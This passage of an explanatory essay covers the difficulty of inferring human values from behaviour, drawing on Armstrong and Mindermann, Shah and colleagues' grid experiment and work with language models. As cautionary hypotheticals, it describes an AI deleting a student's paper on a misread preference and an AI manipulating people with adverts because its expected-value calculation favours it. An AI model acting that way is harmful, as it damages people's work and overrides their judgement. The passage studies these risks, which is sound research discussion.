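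It is also unclear what the goals would be. Christiano's best guess is that the brain optimises something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their values. He suspects that cognitive science will eventually tell us that the question of what the brain optimises wasn't well defined. A commenter suggested that when someone's preference is unclear, an AI could try to preserve the person's ability to act for themselves, even if that satisfies their preferences less well. This rule may be sensible, but it is another assumption that designers would have to supply.

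### Bounded rationality without a definition

Many models seem to avoid these difficulties by treating people as rational within limits. Armstrong objects in *Bounded rationality abounds in models, not explicitly defined* (2018) that they often do this just by giving people a short list of options. He notes that he didn't patent a cure for all cancers last night, although it might be possible to work one out from basic physics and published research. That doesn't mean he wants people to have cancer, because he couldn't think of the cure.

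An economic model would leave the cure off the list of options and then describe Armstrong as perfectly rational. A consumer in such a model chooses between a few goods and can't invent a substitute, beg or start a political movement. Armstrong accepts that these models can be useful, but he warns against concluding from their success that people are rational. The modeller chooses the list of options, and that choice determines much of the behaviour that the planner is supposed to explain. An AI might also have options that no human would think of, so a list that works for people could be badly wrong for the AI.

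One reader defended short lists as describing the options a person is actually considering. Armstrong partly agreed, but said people can also think up new options with some effort, so a realistic model would have to explain when they try and what they find. In an earlier post, *Model of human (ir)rationality*, he used a function that determines which actions a person can conceive of, given what they have seen and done so far. Someone still has to specify that function, which is the same difficulty as with the shopper who noticed only one packet of peanuts.

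The term "bounded rationality" is ambiguous. The discussion forum LessWrong's entry defines it as a type of rationality in which an agent does the best it can with limited resources, but in value learning it usually means a source of mistakes. Researchers who favour the first meaning try to explain biases as sensible ways of saving mental effort, which could help to identify the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this would be enough. A bias may have been a good solution for our ancestors, but to infer our goals from that, we would have to assume that we want roughly what evolution selected for.

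### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which reward functions are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. Soft-max is one of them, since it assumes that better options are more likely to be chosen. The aim is to find weaker assumptions that let more be learned from the data.

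A designer could assume only that people are close to rational and let the AI learn how they differ from it. Under this assumption, Maria is very unlikely to be anti-rational. The approach works best where people are competent, so it is least reliable for the decisions they most need help with.

We can also study people in tasks where we already know what they want. Suppose Maria is hurrying home and we know that she wants the faster road. If she takes whichever road is faster, sometimes the left and sometimes the right, she can't be anti-rational or just following a fixed habit. If she chooses drinks the same way she chooses roads, her choice of tea shows that she prefers it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses known rewards to infer beliefs instead. If a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, an observer can use their play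 to estimate what they believe about the effects of their actions.

This depends on Maria using the same planner for roads and drinks. Pooling many tasks relies on the same assumption and still isn't enough on its own, because if Maria is rational in a thousand tasks, an anti-rational planner with a thousand reversed reward functions fits her choices equally well.

We could also ask Maria what she wanted. If she said that she wanted coffee and pressed the wrong button, most people would believe her. But her answer is behaviour too, and a copying planner could produce it as easily as her choices. To learn from her answer, the AI has to assume that she is sincere and understands herself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people overlook their own biases, and that their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

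### An experiment with simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested some of these assumptions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If an AI assumed that the student was giving in to short-term rewards, it might infer that they enjoy writing through the night and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

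The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of planner: perfect, short-sighted, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, overconfident that their moves would work, and underconfident that they would. Each type also had a soft-max version, making 12 in all.

The AI modelled the planner with a neural network that took a map and a reward function and returned the probability of each action in each square. If the network's output didn't match the observed behaviour, the AI could adjust either the network or the rewards. Shah and colleagues compared two ways of making these adjustments.

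The first used known rewards:

1. Take 7,000 grids with known rewards and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour.
2. Keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards on 1,000 other grids until its output matches the behaviour there.

The second used no known rewards but assumed that the person was close to rational:

1. Train the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated grids.
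2. Keep it fixed and infer the rewards on 8,000 grids from the person's behaviour.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to improve the fit.

Each method's score is the share of the greatest possible true reward that perfect planning collects using the rewards the method inferred. The table averages these scores over the six kinds of people without soft-max noise and the six with it.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All 12 |
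|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes soft-max | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns both, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns both, without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

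Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. When the people were perfect planners, the exact calculation achieved 98% and the learning methods less than 90%. This comparison favours the exact calculation, because its assumptions matched how those people planned. When the people followed soft-max without any other bias, the exact calculation achieved only 9%, while both learning methods achieved 91%.

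The method in the fifth row makes no normative assumption. It scored 2.6% for each of the 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the network attributed all their behaviour to the planner and learned nothing about the rewards. Yet it best predicted their actions on new grids. For perfect planners, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good, but it recovered the rewards best. An engineer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that learned almost nothing about the rewards.

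The conditions were also unusually favourable to learning. Each simulated person had the same bias across thousands of similar grids, whereas Shah and colleagues expect real people to use different shortcuts in different tasks. They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

### Experiments on the person

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an AI could detect a person's bias by changing what happens to them instead of only watching. Their simulated users repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results, but some misperceive the results.

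Suppose Maria gets a good lunch 80% of the time at one café and 40% at another, but fails to notice half of the good ones. The cafés then seem good to her 40% and 20% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person who starts with the same expectations and whose cafés really are good 40% and 20% of the time. An AI that sees only her choices can't tell which of these two people she is, however long it watches.

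In this case, the AI would still send her to the right café. But suppose she mistook every good lunch for a bad one and vice versa. The cafés would seem good 20% and 60% of the time, so she would favour the worse one and behave just like an unbiased person for whom it was better. This is a version of the anti-rational planner in which the fault lies in perception.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect by experiment. Users with this bias dismiss bad results from an option they believe in, and the more confident they are, the more they dismiss. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 choices. To identify biased users, the AI makes an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users give up on it, while biased users keep choosing it. After 16 failures in a row, the next choices of the two types overlapped by no more than 10%.

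The same test wouldn't reveal that Maria overlooks good lunches, because a bad lunch seems bad both to her and to an unbiased person. The test also works only if the user belongs to one of the types the AI is considering. A real person might return to a failing café out of habit or because a friend works there. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice, and that AI systems should never fabricate results.

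An AI can also change the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The buyers may be rational and now want the product, or the advert may have overridden their judgement. Suppose the AI gives the first explanation a probability of only 1%, but satisfying the new desire would be worth 1,000 if it were real. Manipulating someone is then worth 10 on average, even if it is worth nothing under the other explanation, so the AI will do it if leaving them alone is worth 5.

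### What language models add

More accurate predictors of human choice, such as Centaur, don't escape the theorem, which already allows for a perfect description of behaviour.

Language models also have the advantage of learning from a huge amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticise each other's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that they must share normative assumptions. A language model can pick up these assumptions from text, so nobody has to write them down one by one.

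*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning, which infers someone's goals from their actions. Its test scenes include a small town with only fast food and doughnuts, and a day when Alice is ill and needs something plain. Most people would recognize that eating a doughnut in that town is weak evidence of what someone likes. If a language model can make the same inference, it can supply background knowledge that a hand-written list of options leaves out.

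This moves the assumption into the language model. People's written judgements about mistakes are themselves human behaviour, so a designer still has to assume they are roughly correct. In Horter and colleagues' method, for instance, the developers trust a second language model to decide which choices are biased. This can be a better assumption than soft-max, but it is harder to inspect. It may also be wrong in a consistent direction, since language models tend to overestimate how rational people are.

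People can check some of the inferences themselves. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), about 900 people made choices about moral dilemmas or films. In one version of the method, a program described in words the three strongest preferences it had inferred, and each person could confirm or remove them. If Dana's choices suggested that she cares more about bonuses than prospects, she could remove that inference and reveal a mistake that her choices alone would not show. But if she has never noticed that she is short-sighted, she may well confirm the inference.
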